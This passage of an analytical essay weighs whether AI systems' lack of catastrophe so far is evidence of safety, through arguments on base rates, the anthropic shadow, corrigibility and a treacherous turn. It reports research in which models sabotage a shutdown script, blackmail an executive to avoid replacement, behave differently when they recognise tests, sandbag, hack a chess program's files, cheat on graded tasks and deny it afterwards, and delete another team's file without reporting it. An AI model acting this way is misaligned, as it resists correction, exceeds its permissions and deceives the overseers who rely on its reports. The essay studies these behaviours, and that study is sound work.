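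A similar dispute arose over internet security. Eric Jardine argued that the internet was getting safer if attacks were measured relative to the growing size of the network. In a column called *The Denominator*, the computer-security researcher Dan Geer (2015) agreed that raw counts mislead, but replied that rates can also mislead when a few rare events cause most of the damage. He quoted the essayist Nassim Taleb's remark that nuclear bombs explode less often than ordinary shells but are no safer.

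Geer also answered people who say that a great cyberattack would have happened by now. On 18 September 2001 a fast-spreading virus called Nimda began installing back doors on computers. An older virus, which made modems dial the emergency number 911 repeatedly, was still available online. Geer argues that if anyone had thought to send it through those back doors, emergency lines could have failed across the United States by the next morning. He concludes that quiet days do not make a major attack less likely, only more surprising. That goes too far, because someone unsure how common such attacks are should worry slightly less with each quiet year. But a count of disasters leaves out near misses like the one Geer describes.

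The 53% bound is also not an estimate of the risk from AI. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have taken without a serious reaction. The upper bound on its risk is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Yet a doctor who expected the new agent to resemble the old one would now put the risk at about 0.02%. When nothing has happened yet, the estimate depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues show that even the starting assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give widely different results.

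Zero is also a bad estimate of the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the lack of earlier false alarms had meant that false alarms were impossible, she would certainly have had the disorder. At a more reasonable estimate of one false alarm in 14,000 tests, the chance that she had it was about 5%.

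### The chicken and the patient

The best-known warning against trusting a good record comes from Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In the chapter "On Induction", he describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck, and remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

A farmer who wants a pet and a farmer who wants a dinner would both feed the chicken every day. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, and the chicken learns no more about the farmer's intentions from a thousand meals than from one. It would learn more by finding out why he feeds it. Similarly, we would expect no catastrophe in 2026 whether current AI systems are harmless because they are weak or because their developers have given them good goals. In the first case the good record may end when the systems become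 strong, while in the second it could last.

The story does not show that AI is dangerous, since many people feed their animals until the animals die of old age. Russell still thought that the more often two things occur together, the more likely they are to do so again, though this is never certain. He added that other facts can change the probability a great deal. Someone who has seen only white swans has some reason to think all swans are white, but less reason after learning how much color varies within other species. Similarly, AI systems are changing quickly, which makes their past behavior a weaker guide to the future.

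Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discusses the mockery that cautious people face in *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and later 500 mg, and the patient takes both without harm. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

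Alexander argues that if someone warns that something will happen eventually and so might happen now, the warning is not a failed prediction when it doesn't happen now. This is correct but limited. The doctor said only that 100 mg might be fatal, and the patient's survival hardly contradicts that.

But Alexander chose how the story ends. Almost any drug is poisonous in a large enough dose, whereas people disagree about whether there is any level of capability at which AI would be catastrophic. If the drug had been harmless, the doctor could have kept giving the same warning at 2,000 mg and 4,000 mg, with no more reason than before. The story shows that the patient reasoned badly, but a doctor who wants to be believed should also say what result would end the warnings.

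### When failed warnings count

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, once compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee, as algon33 mentions in a blog post. Alexander criticized this comparison. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, and it is just as easy to find dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. To support a general rule that alarms are usually false, someone would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers in a fair sample, and an example picked to make the point is not a fair sample.

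Alexander admitted that people who worry about AI sometimes argue the same way. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong, but it is no better as evidence about superintelligence than the mistaken fears about coffee.

algon33 points out that many of the alarms people now laugh at were partly correct. Coffee houses did help revolutionaries organize, and mechanical looms did put textile workers out of work. This is a fair correction to the usual list of silly panics, but it does little for the classic fears. Society survived the looms, as algon33 acknowledges, and the dispute about AI is over whether it would survive.

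Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more serious case from history in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He argues that since the First World War, Western societies have believed in one technological apocalypse after another, including bombers, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and nuclear winter. In his account, thinkers first describe something that could destroy civilization in principle. Popularizers then say it will happen soon, without good evidence for the timing. After 20 or 30 years, people get bored and move on. He thinks fears of AI follow the same pattern, and that readers should insist on a complete argument before believing the next story of this kind because the public has such an appetite for them.

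Some of his cases are predictions that clearly failed. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air power. European civilization survived that war, despite bombing on a huge scale. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s, which did not happen. Ehrlich later helped lead the campaign about nuclear winter, and people who remembered his first forecast had good reason to check the new one more carefully.

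Other cases are less clear. Many people said that a nuclear war would destroy civilization, but nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, so the prediction is untested. Warnings about superintelligence are also untested. By Palladium's own account, most wealthy countries responded to pollution in the 1970s by requiring filters, treatment plants and safer landfills, so warnings about pollution may have helped to prevent the predicted harm.

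Landau-Taylor accepts that each forecast needs to be judged on its technical merits, and he is right not to go further. Ehrlich's mistake about famine is a reason to trust Ehrlich less, but it has almost no bearing on whether Carlsmith's premises are true. At most, a long list of other people's failures justifies starting with a lower probability for any new forecast of doom. Someone who has already lowered that probability has no reason to lower it again when a critic repeats the list.

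A forecaster's own failed forecasts matter more, especially if they were confident. Suppose one person gave a 90% chance of disaster at each of three levels of AI, another gave 5% at each, and no disaster happened at any of them. The first person's forecasts implied a 0.1% chance of that outcome, and the second person's implied about 86%. The odds that a critic who had said there was no danger is right should therefore rise a thousandfold relative to the first forecaster, but only about 17% relative to the second.

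It is fair to count a failed warning against someone if the warning gave a high probability, the conditions it described came about, and the critic also counts that person's successful forecasts. Anyone who said that GPT-4 would probably kill everyone should lose most of their credibility on the subject. Yudkowsky had called the same model too weak to change the outcome, so its harmlessness doesn't count against him.

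Landau-Taylor has a good reply to this. He observes that the most careful writers speak only of possible scenarios, so events never publicly prove them wrong, while popularizers use their authority to support much bolder claims. He cites the "AI 2027" scenario. Its team later emphasized that 2027 had been only their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. This clarification was reasonable, because a most likely year can easily be wrong. But writers who choose a memorable title should expect people to remember it, and they could do more to correct readers who mistake a possibility for a prediction.

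### What would count against the fears

The blogger segyges complains in *Against Doom and Pause AI* that as AI has changed, "team doom has, seemingly, not changed any of its opinions". Carlsmith is an exception, since he more than doubled his estimate of the risk in 2022. But a critic could fairly ask what would make him or anyone else lower their estimate.

If a disaster would make people more worried about AI, then by probability theory its absence must make them at least a little less worried. This reduction should grow as AI reaches the levels at which they expected trouble.

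The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against danger today, but it would be strong evidence if it continued through several more levels of capability. To extend the worked example, suppose the 0.40 probability of danger at higher levels is divided equally among the next four levels, and that once AI is dangerous, each level has a 0.3 chance of passing without a catastrophe. As AI passes the four levels without one, the total probability of danger falls from 0.535 to 0.47, then 0.38, 0.26 and finally about 0.10.

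This works only if people say in advance where they expect the danger. Someone who keeps moving the 0.40 to levels that AI has not yet reached will never have to change their mind, and critics would be right to stop listening. People don't have to give a date. Landau-Taylor notes that Yudkowsky refuses to, and someone can consistently be unsure when a system will arrive but fairly sure what it would do. But people who won't name a date should name a level that others can recognize, such as agents running year-long projects without supervision.

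People can test parts of the nuclear winter theory, like parts of Carlsmith's argument, without waiting for a disaster. The theory requires smoke from burning cities to rise into the stratosphere and stay there for years. According to Landau-Taylor, smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but dispersed faster than the models had forecast. He may be too quick to dismiss the theory on that evidence, since neither fire was a burning city, but people still learned something about the theory from these fires.

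The evidence so far includes the break-ins of 2026 as well as the absence of catastrophe. If the break-ins were twice as likely in a world where AI is or will become dangerous as in one where it is always safe, counting them would raise the total danger in the example from 0.535 to about 0.70. Huang, who regards such episodes as ordinary engineering failures, would say they were about equally likely in both worlds. This disagreement affects the total more than the quiet years do.

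### Extinctions that nobody can record

People can only look back on predictions of human extinction that failed, because nobody would be left to look back on one that came true. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions for making an observation limit what the observer can find. Some people conclude that our survival so far is no evidence of safety.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop this idea for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The anthropic shadow of their title is the set of disasters that we cannot find in our recent past because we would not exist if they had happened. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. Among the histories in which people are still around, the share containing the catastrophe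 is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P = 0.5) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Among histories in which humanity survives, the share that include the catastrophe is 0.05 divided by 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who relied on their own history would therefore underestimate the chance of the catastrophe by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

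If every AI catastrophe would kill everyone, applying this to AI would mean replacing the 0.3 in the worked example with 1, and the total danger would stay at 0.60. Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural risks and do not apply it to AI in this way. They note that deep history generally reveals little about dangers that people create.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He accepts that, among worlds where life has survived, the historical record tends to contain fewer potentially deadly events than their true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. He concludes that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reasonable guide to the risk.

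Toby Crisford had made much the same argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using an imaginary planet where catastrophes never kill everyone, but each may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the underlying rate would suggest. But they should not correct for this, because a blue sky is also more likely if catastrophes are rare.

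Crisford uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk, even though people can't observe being dead as they could observe a green sky. A player picks one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving gave no evidence about which gun the player had, it wouldn't matter whether they kept it for a second round. But players who plan to keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who plan to switch have about one in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

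Crisford found that the anthropic shadow can still hold if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and people reason as if they were a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. He considers that choice of observers arbitrary, and it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean on another planet.

The critics seem to be right, so people who fear AI should not use the anthropic shadow to dismiss the years without a catastrophe. Much of what they fear would leave witnesses. People could survive a permanent loss of control, and they would certainly notice a trillion dollars of damage. However, these four years are evidence only about the models people have used. They are a reason to think today's models are fairly safe, but a much more capable model may carry a different risk.

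## Whether well-behaved models show that alignment is easy

An AI system can go years without causing a catastrophe either because it has good goals or because it is too weak to cause one. To distinguish these explanations, proponents of the second form of the argument look at how models behave when people instruct them, correct them or switch them off. If models behave well because developers have found a reliable way to align them, stronger models may behave well too.

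### Barnett's case

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the case for AI doom, first made the narrower argument that GPT-4 seemed to understand human values fairly well, and that this should lead Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI to think alignment was easier than they had expected. The usual reply was that understanding human values had never been the hard part. In 2014, Bostrom had already described an AI that knows what its programmers meant but pursues only the goal they gave it.

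*Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong essay, criticizes Bostrom's book on the grounds that AIs "will in fact probably understand what we mean". The objection is stronger if it is about when AIs gain this understanding. If developers had to fix a machine's goals before it understood much about people, they would have to specify those goals crudely. But developers can use a language model's understanding of words like "honest" while they are still training it.

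In a later post, written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, Barnett made the bolder claim that language models do what people want as well as understand it. He complained that people kept replying to the claim about understanding, and he wrote out a typical conversation in which the other person never notices the difference.

Barnett calls models trained to follow instructions "weak AGIs", so he accepts a modest version of step 2. He says they do what many people around 2015 expected to be hard for a general AI. They let people shut them down, pursue long-term goals only if trained to, and carry out the intention behind an instruction for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. A language model can explain what an off switch is and what would happen if someone used it, but this knowledge doesn't give it a drive to protect itself. Barnett thinks this goes against Bostrom's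 theory.

He argues that people should update significantly toward alignment being easier. He does not claim that alignment is solved, or that developers should go all the way to superintelligence without worrying, and he grants that methods that work on GPT-4 may fail on a far more intelligent system. His claim is a version of the weak conclusion, and a better one than most because he points to specific behavior that could have turned out differently.

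One reader asked Barnett for citations to show that people had expected this to be hard. The reader had found a discussion from early 2016 of a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to start with a weak aligned AGI and use it to build stronger ones. Most of the commenters were willing to grant him the weak aligned AGI but doubted the later steps. One discussion cannot show what everybody thought, but it suggests that some of the people Barnett had in mind were worried about a later stage all along.

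How much someone should change their mind also depends on whose fears they are assessing. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to resist being switched off, so a general system that understands its off switch and doesn't interfere with it is at least mild evidence against his view. Bostrom expected weaker systems to behave well, so the same system is much less evidence against his view.

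### Roko's stronger claim

Roko, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argued that people already have an aligned AGI, a conclusion that Barnett had avoided. In late 2024, Roko published the essay *The Dissolution of AI Safety* and defended it in a long discussion with readers. The defense relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Roko argued that if RLHF produces a model whose text consistently reflects human value judgments, the model is aligned "by definition". According to Roko, the model has no lasting memory in which to hide a plan, so it cares about human values in the only way a text generator can.

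A commenter, MondSemmel, replied that a model could meet this definition and still do harm, and that RLHF cannot guarantee consistent output. Another reader brought up jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse.

Other readers disputed the point about memory. A model reuses some of its internal calculations as it writes and can read its own earlier text. This may not matter much in a short chat, but an agent that works for days and keeps notes could carry a plan from one day to the next.

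In a thought experiment from the discussion, an AI creates a copy of Satan, works out his preferences, prints sentences that he would rank near the bottom, and then destroys the copy. Its output might be pleasant. Whether to call this AI misaligned is partly a question of terminology, but good output does not guarantee that everything inside a system is good. The copy is harmless only as long as it has no other way to affect the world.

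The most practical objection was that people would not stop at chatbots. One reader pointed out that it is easy to turn a good language model into an agent. Roko answered that if agents are dangerous, people can choose not to build them, so the remaining problem is coordination. The reader had not yet heard a workable idea for how to coordinate. Two years later, companies sell agents that work for days, so Roko's conclusion now needs evidence about agents.

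### Two routes to a treacherous turn

Barnett's critics reply that the treacherous turn would look like this at first. In Bostrom's 2014 story, the improving record of automated vehicles persuades people that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general machine in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot do damage. It behaves well, and their confidence grows as they make it more intelligent. The results seem to settle the matter, so the researchers go ahead.

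Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind "AI 2027", quoted Bostrom's story in reply to Barnett. He said that people who worried about AGI had always expected it to follow instructions while it was too weak to seize power. Barnett answered that this would be a good rebuttal only if current models were pretending to be helpful as part of a long-term plan to take over, and he saw no sign of that. He added that people in the story infer safety from narrow systems such as cars, while language models are general in the ways Bostrom thought could be dangerous.

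Kokotajlo agreed that pretense was Bostrom's main example, but he pointed to a second route in the same chapter, in which an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving roughly as the sponsor wants. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that it could make the sponsor happier, and more reliably so, by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. At no point does it lie about its goal or change it.

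Kokotajlo thought something similar might be true of GPT-4. Its values might differ slightly from what people wanted, even though it wasn't plotting against anyone, and a vastly more intelligent system with the same values might notice the difference and act on it. He was not confident of this, and he admitted that developers would probably train future models from scratch rather than just make GPT-4 smarter, which would change the models' values. Barnett found this plausible but kept his update, because Bostrom's central example still did not fit language models.

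Barnett was right about that, but the second route makes his evidence much weaker than it first appears. A sincere wish to help is reassuring only if what the system counts as help stays acceptable once it has more options. Separately, Barnett doubts the treacherous turn because he thinks no single AI is likely to become strong enough to take over the world by surprise. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he lists his skepticism about such a turn among the ideas that make him more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

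### Knowledge before agency

Kokotajlo agreed that language models were good news in one respect. In an older picture of how AGI would arrive, developers would train a system on increasingly hard video games and simulated worlds. It would learn to pursue goals before it learned about people, so by the time it seemed friendly it might already be plotting. Language models instead acquired broad knowledge of the world while they were still poor at pursuing goals.

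Kokotajlo thought this order gave researchers time to study the inside of models, to use weaker AIs to monitor stronger ones and to read the reasoning models write out before they answer. He had become more hopeful about the technical problem several times, and he attributed less than half of that change to language models. But he had become more pessimistic about whether companies and governments would coordinate in time, and he still put the chance of doom above 50%.

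Barnett and Kokotajlo disagreed about what would happen as models became better agents. Barnett forecast that over the next few years, and with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power, models would stay about as corrigible (willing to let people correct them or shut them down) as they were. Kokotajlo thought they probably would not. He thought developers' methods for making models corrigible were little more than prompts and imperfect training, and he doubted these would work on a system that developers continually trained on long, difficult tasks and then asked to design its own successor.

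Barnett also made the good point that if developers can easily build AI that is useful and corrigible, it is a weak reply to say that people never feared this kind of AI. As long as corrigible systems can compete with dangerous ones, people can build the corrigible ones instead. Kokotajlo replied that nobody yet knows how to make capable agents corrigible.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, another essay from the same debate, draws a different conclusion from Barnett's observation. It agrees that language models do not contain a small, human-like schemer quietly maneuvering for power, but takes this as evidence that they fall short of AGI, not that AGI would be safe. The inference is logically fair, since anyone who is sure that AGI would scheme can conclude that a system that doesn't scheme is not AGI. But that person would also have to reject step 2, and would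 need some other way to recognize AGI before it was too late. If bad behavior is the only accepted sign of AGI, no good behavior could ever count against the theory that AGI would scheme.

### How Barnett's forecast has held up

In 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether models would let people shut them down. Each model had to solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 could finish the series only by stopping the script. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, it did so in 79. The Anthropic and Google models tested always allowed the shutdown when instructed to.

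The result with no instruction is ambiguous, because o3 had been asked to finish the problems and might have treated the shutdown as an obstacle it was supposed to get past. The seven runs with the instruction are harder to explain that way. Instrumental convergence requires only that a shutdown get in the way of some other goal, as it did here, so these runs fit the idea even though they don't show that o3 wanted to survive.

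Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments, published in June 2025, put 16 leading models under pressure. Each model controlled the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models almost always behaved properly when nothing threatened their position or the goal they had been given.

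Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options and had seen no comparable blackmail in real use. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant will blackmail anyone. But the experiment is good evidence against the idea that understanding human values is enough to make a model act on them, since several models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. It also shows that a model can behave well in ordinary use and very badly when it has a strong reason to.

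Barnett's forecast has held up fairly well in ordinary use, where people still switch models off and correct them without trouble. It has done worse in tests designed to put a model's task in conflict with human control, and the break-ins of 2026 also occurred while models were pursuing assigned tasks. Some of the tests were artificial, and researchers did not run the same ones on GPT-4 when Barnett made his forecast, so it is hard to say how much has changed. The test results will become more relevant if stronger models face such conflicts more often because they work for longer and have more access.

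### Models that recognize tests

The first of Bostrom's routes, pretending to be aligned, requires a model to be able to tell when people are testing it. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to identify which were from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the human baseline of 0.92.

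A model's ability to recognize tests can change how it behaves. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. In September 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it recognized a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

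A model can behave better in a test without deceiving anyone. It may have learned that test scenarios call for good conduct, or the test's contrived story may not be convincing enough to draw out bad conduct. Even so, the test makes the model look safer than it is, which misleads a developer who wants to know what the model will do when it matters.

Models can also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and access to a document. When the document implied that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the model's abilities, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

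OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was less successful at gaming evaluations. Forkast reports that the model tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of those attempts it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategy did not work. This is reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol but less so about its successors, because stronger models will probably be better at guessing what a test measures.

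Barnett is still right that there is no good evidence that any current model is carrying out a long-term plan to seize power. But his case relied on observable behavior, which becomes less informative as models get better at recognizing when people are observing them.

### Cheating and the second route

In Bostrom's second route, a system finds an unwanted way of achieving the goal it has, without needing to deceive anyone about its goals. The closest behavior in current models is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a loophole without doing the job properly. In a simple case, Palisade told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program too strong for them to beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won a game fairly but hacked the game's software in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the position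 of the pieces. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of its 123 runs.

Ordinary training could easily produce this habit. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model to produce outputs that a grader, usually another program, scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that paying attention to the grader reliably earns high scores on almost any task, so a model might learn to do it in general. The paper cites Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that o3 reasoned about its grader more and more as reinforcement learning went on, before any safety training.

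A model that has learned to please the grader and a model that has learned to do good work will behave identically whenever the grader is accurate. Their behavior differs when they find a mistake in the grading, because the first model will exploit it. A more capable model will find more such mistakes, including ones its developers don't know about, so good behavior in current models could fail to carry over to stronger ones.

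In July 2026 AISI published a study of cheating by AI models in its cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are lower bounds, because AISI used another AI model to review each run and it could miss cases. When asked about the cheating afterwards, most of the models did not admit to doing anything wrong.

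Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Dreadnode, a security company, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports that with ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the added instructions than without them. Models also searched online for answers less and probed the computers that ran the test more.

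That shift is worrying for anyone who hopes to align models by forbidding bad behaviors one at a time. A model that had learned the rule's purpose would also leave the test computers alone. Still, most of the cheating stopped when people asked clearly, as Barnett would expect.

Cheating may be a bigger problem when AI agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and the share that cheated reached 94% when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

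The habit also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results make it hard to infer that a team is safe from tests of one agent at a time. Even if a model cheats in only one run out of 100, a company running thousands of copies will have some that cheat, and the rest may copy them.

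### How much alignment has improved

The best news for Barnett's side came on 1 December 2026, when the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test for cheating, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

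The rates differ greatly between models. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
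| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI's results look like a real improvement. Only months earlier, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model it had evaluated before, according to Forkast. The tests were different, so the rates can't be compared directly, but OpenAI now has the lowest rates on Gray Swan's list. Its newer models are also more capable, so greater capability evidently does not have to bring more cheating.

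The wide gap between the leading developers in these results counts against the claim that alignment is easy. There would be no such gap if good behavior came automatically with capability or with the standard way of training language models. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI likewise concluded that cheating depends heavily on the techniques developers use to train a model. This is encouraging because it means developers can do something about cheating, but some will not, for lack of skill, money or interest. Even if a company chooses the best-behaved model as its assistant, the public is still affected by what the worst-behaved agents do.

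A rate of 0.8% is very good for one agent on ordinary tasks, but it is harder to say what it implies about stronger systems. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but a model might still recognize that it is being tested. A grader can also count only the cheating it detects. The table could look the same whether OpenAI had taught its models to be honest or to avoid the kinds of cheating that people know how to look for.

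An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo shows how hard these explanations are to separate. In September 2025, they reported training two models to consult a short set of rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include lying to users and secretly breaking rules. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. After training, the models' written reasoning also included more statements that they might be in a test. When the researchers added or removed such statements, they found that recognizing a test made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from the models getting better at noticing tests, although the researchers could not say how much.

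Training can also make a model's behavior worse. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This gives developers a strong reason to fix cheating early. It also suggests that what a model learns from one kind of task can affect its behavior well beyond that task, so if developers manage to teach honesty on many tasks, honesty might spread too.

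*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, takes a position between Barnett and his critics. Its author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The essay compares alignment with other large projects by how much work they took. It estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, while rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program took about 3.5 million. Researchers have so far put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety.

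On this basis, the author guesses that alignment is harder than steam engine safety, probably easier than Apollo, and perhaps 10% to 20% done. The numbers are very rough, because most of them came from asking chatbots, and one of ChatGPT's estimates for AI safety did not overlap with Claude's. The amount of work done so far also doesn't show how much of it will apply to systems smarter than people. If most of it does, alignment may be a matter of adding one precaution after another, as in aviation. If it doesn't, researchers may have learned less from today's well-behaved models than it seems. The author leans toward the first view, but still expects superintelligence to arrive before the work is finished, and does not want to leave the rest to an unsupervised AGI.

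## Whether the absence of a sudden takeoff counts against the fears

The third form of the argument is about speed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to leave people far behind by designing better machines, and some later writers thought this could happen within days or months. Several companies now sell models that some people call AGI, and none of these models has become a superintelligence. David Sacks and Tyler Cowen take this as evidence against the fears.

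### How an intelligence explosion would work

An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Research then goes faster, so better systems arrive sooner. Those systems do more of the work, or do it better, and research speeds up again. People also call this recursive self-improvement, although a model doesn't have to rewrite itself and can instead help build its successor.

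The loop may not run away. Better AI shortens the wait for the next improvement, but researchers use up the easy ideas first, and they need computer chips to test new ones. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year and that each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before. If q is not 1, the number of years needed for n doublings is

(1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

Ten doublings, which multiply ability by about a thousand, take very different lengths of time depending on q:

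| q | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 26 years |

These numbers are only illustrative, and physical limits would eventually stop any real explosion. But all four cases are identical for the first year, so someone who had seen no explosion by the end of it would have learned nothing about which case they were in.

Nobody has a good estimate of q. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, ask how much progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on improving AI. They argue that the debate relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to get better ones. The start of the loop may also be hard to see. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that it has no single starting moment, though he thinks that at some point it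 will clearly have begun.

### What Sacks and Cowen argued

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* notes. He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

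Sacks thought the opposite of a rapid takeoff was happening. The leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should not be possible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. The models were also specializing, for example in coding or mathematics, instead of one becoming all-knowing. He added that "this could change".

Sacks argued that the doomers predicted a particular route to superintelligence, and that AI has so far taken a different one. He did not claim, as step 2 does, that AGI had arrived. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself", and wrote that models still could not set their own objectives and needed a lot of prompting and checking.

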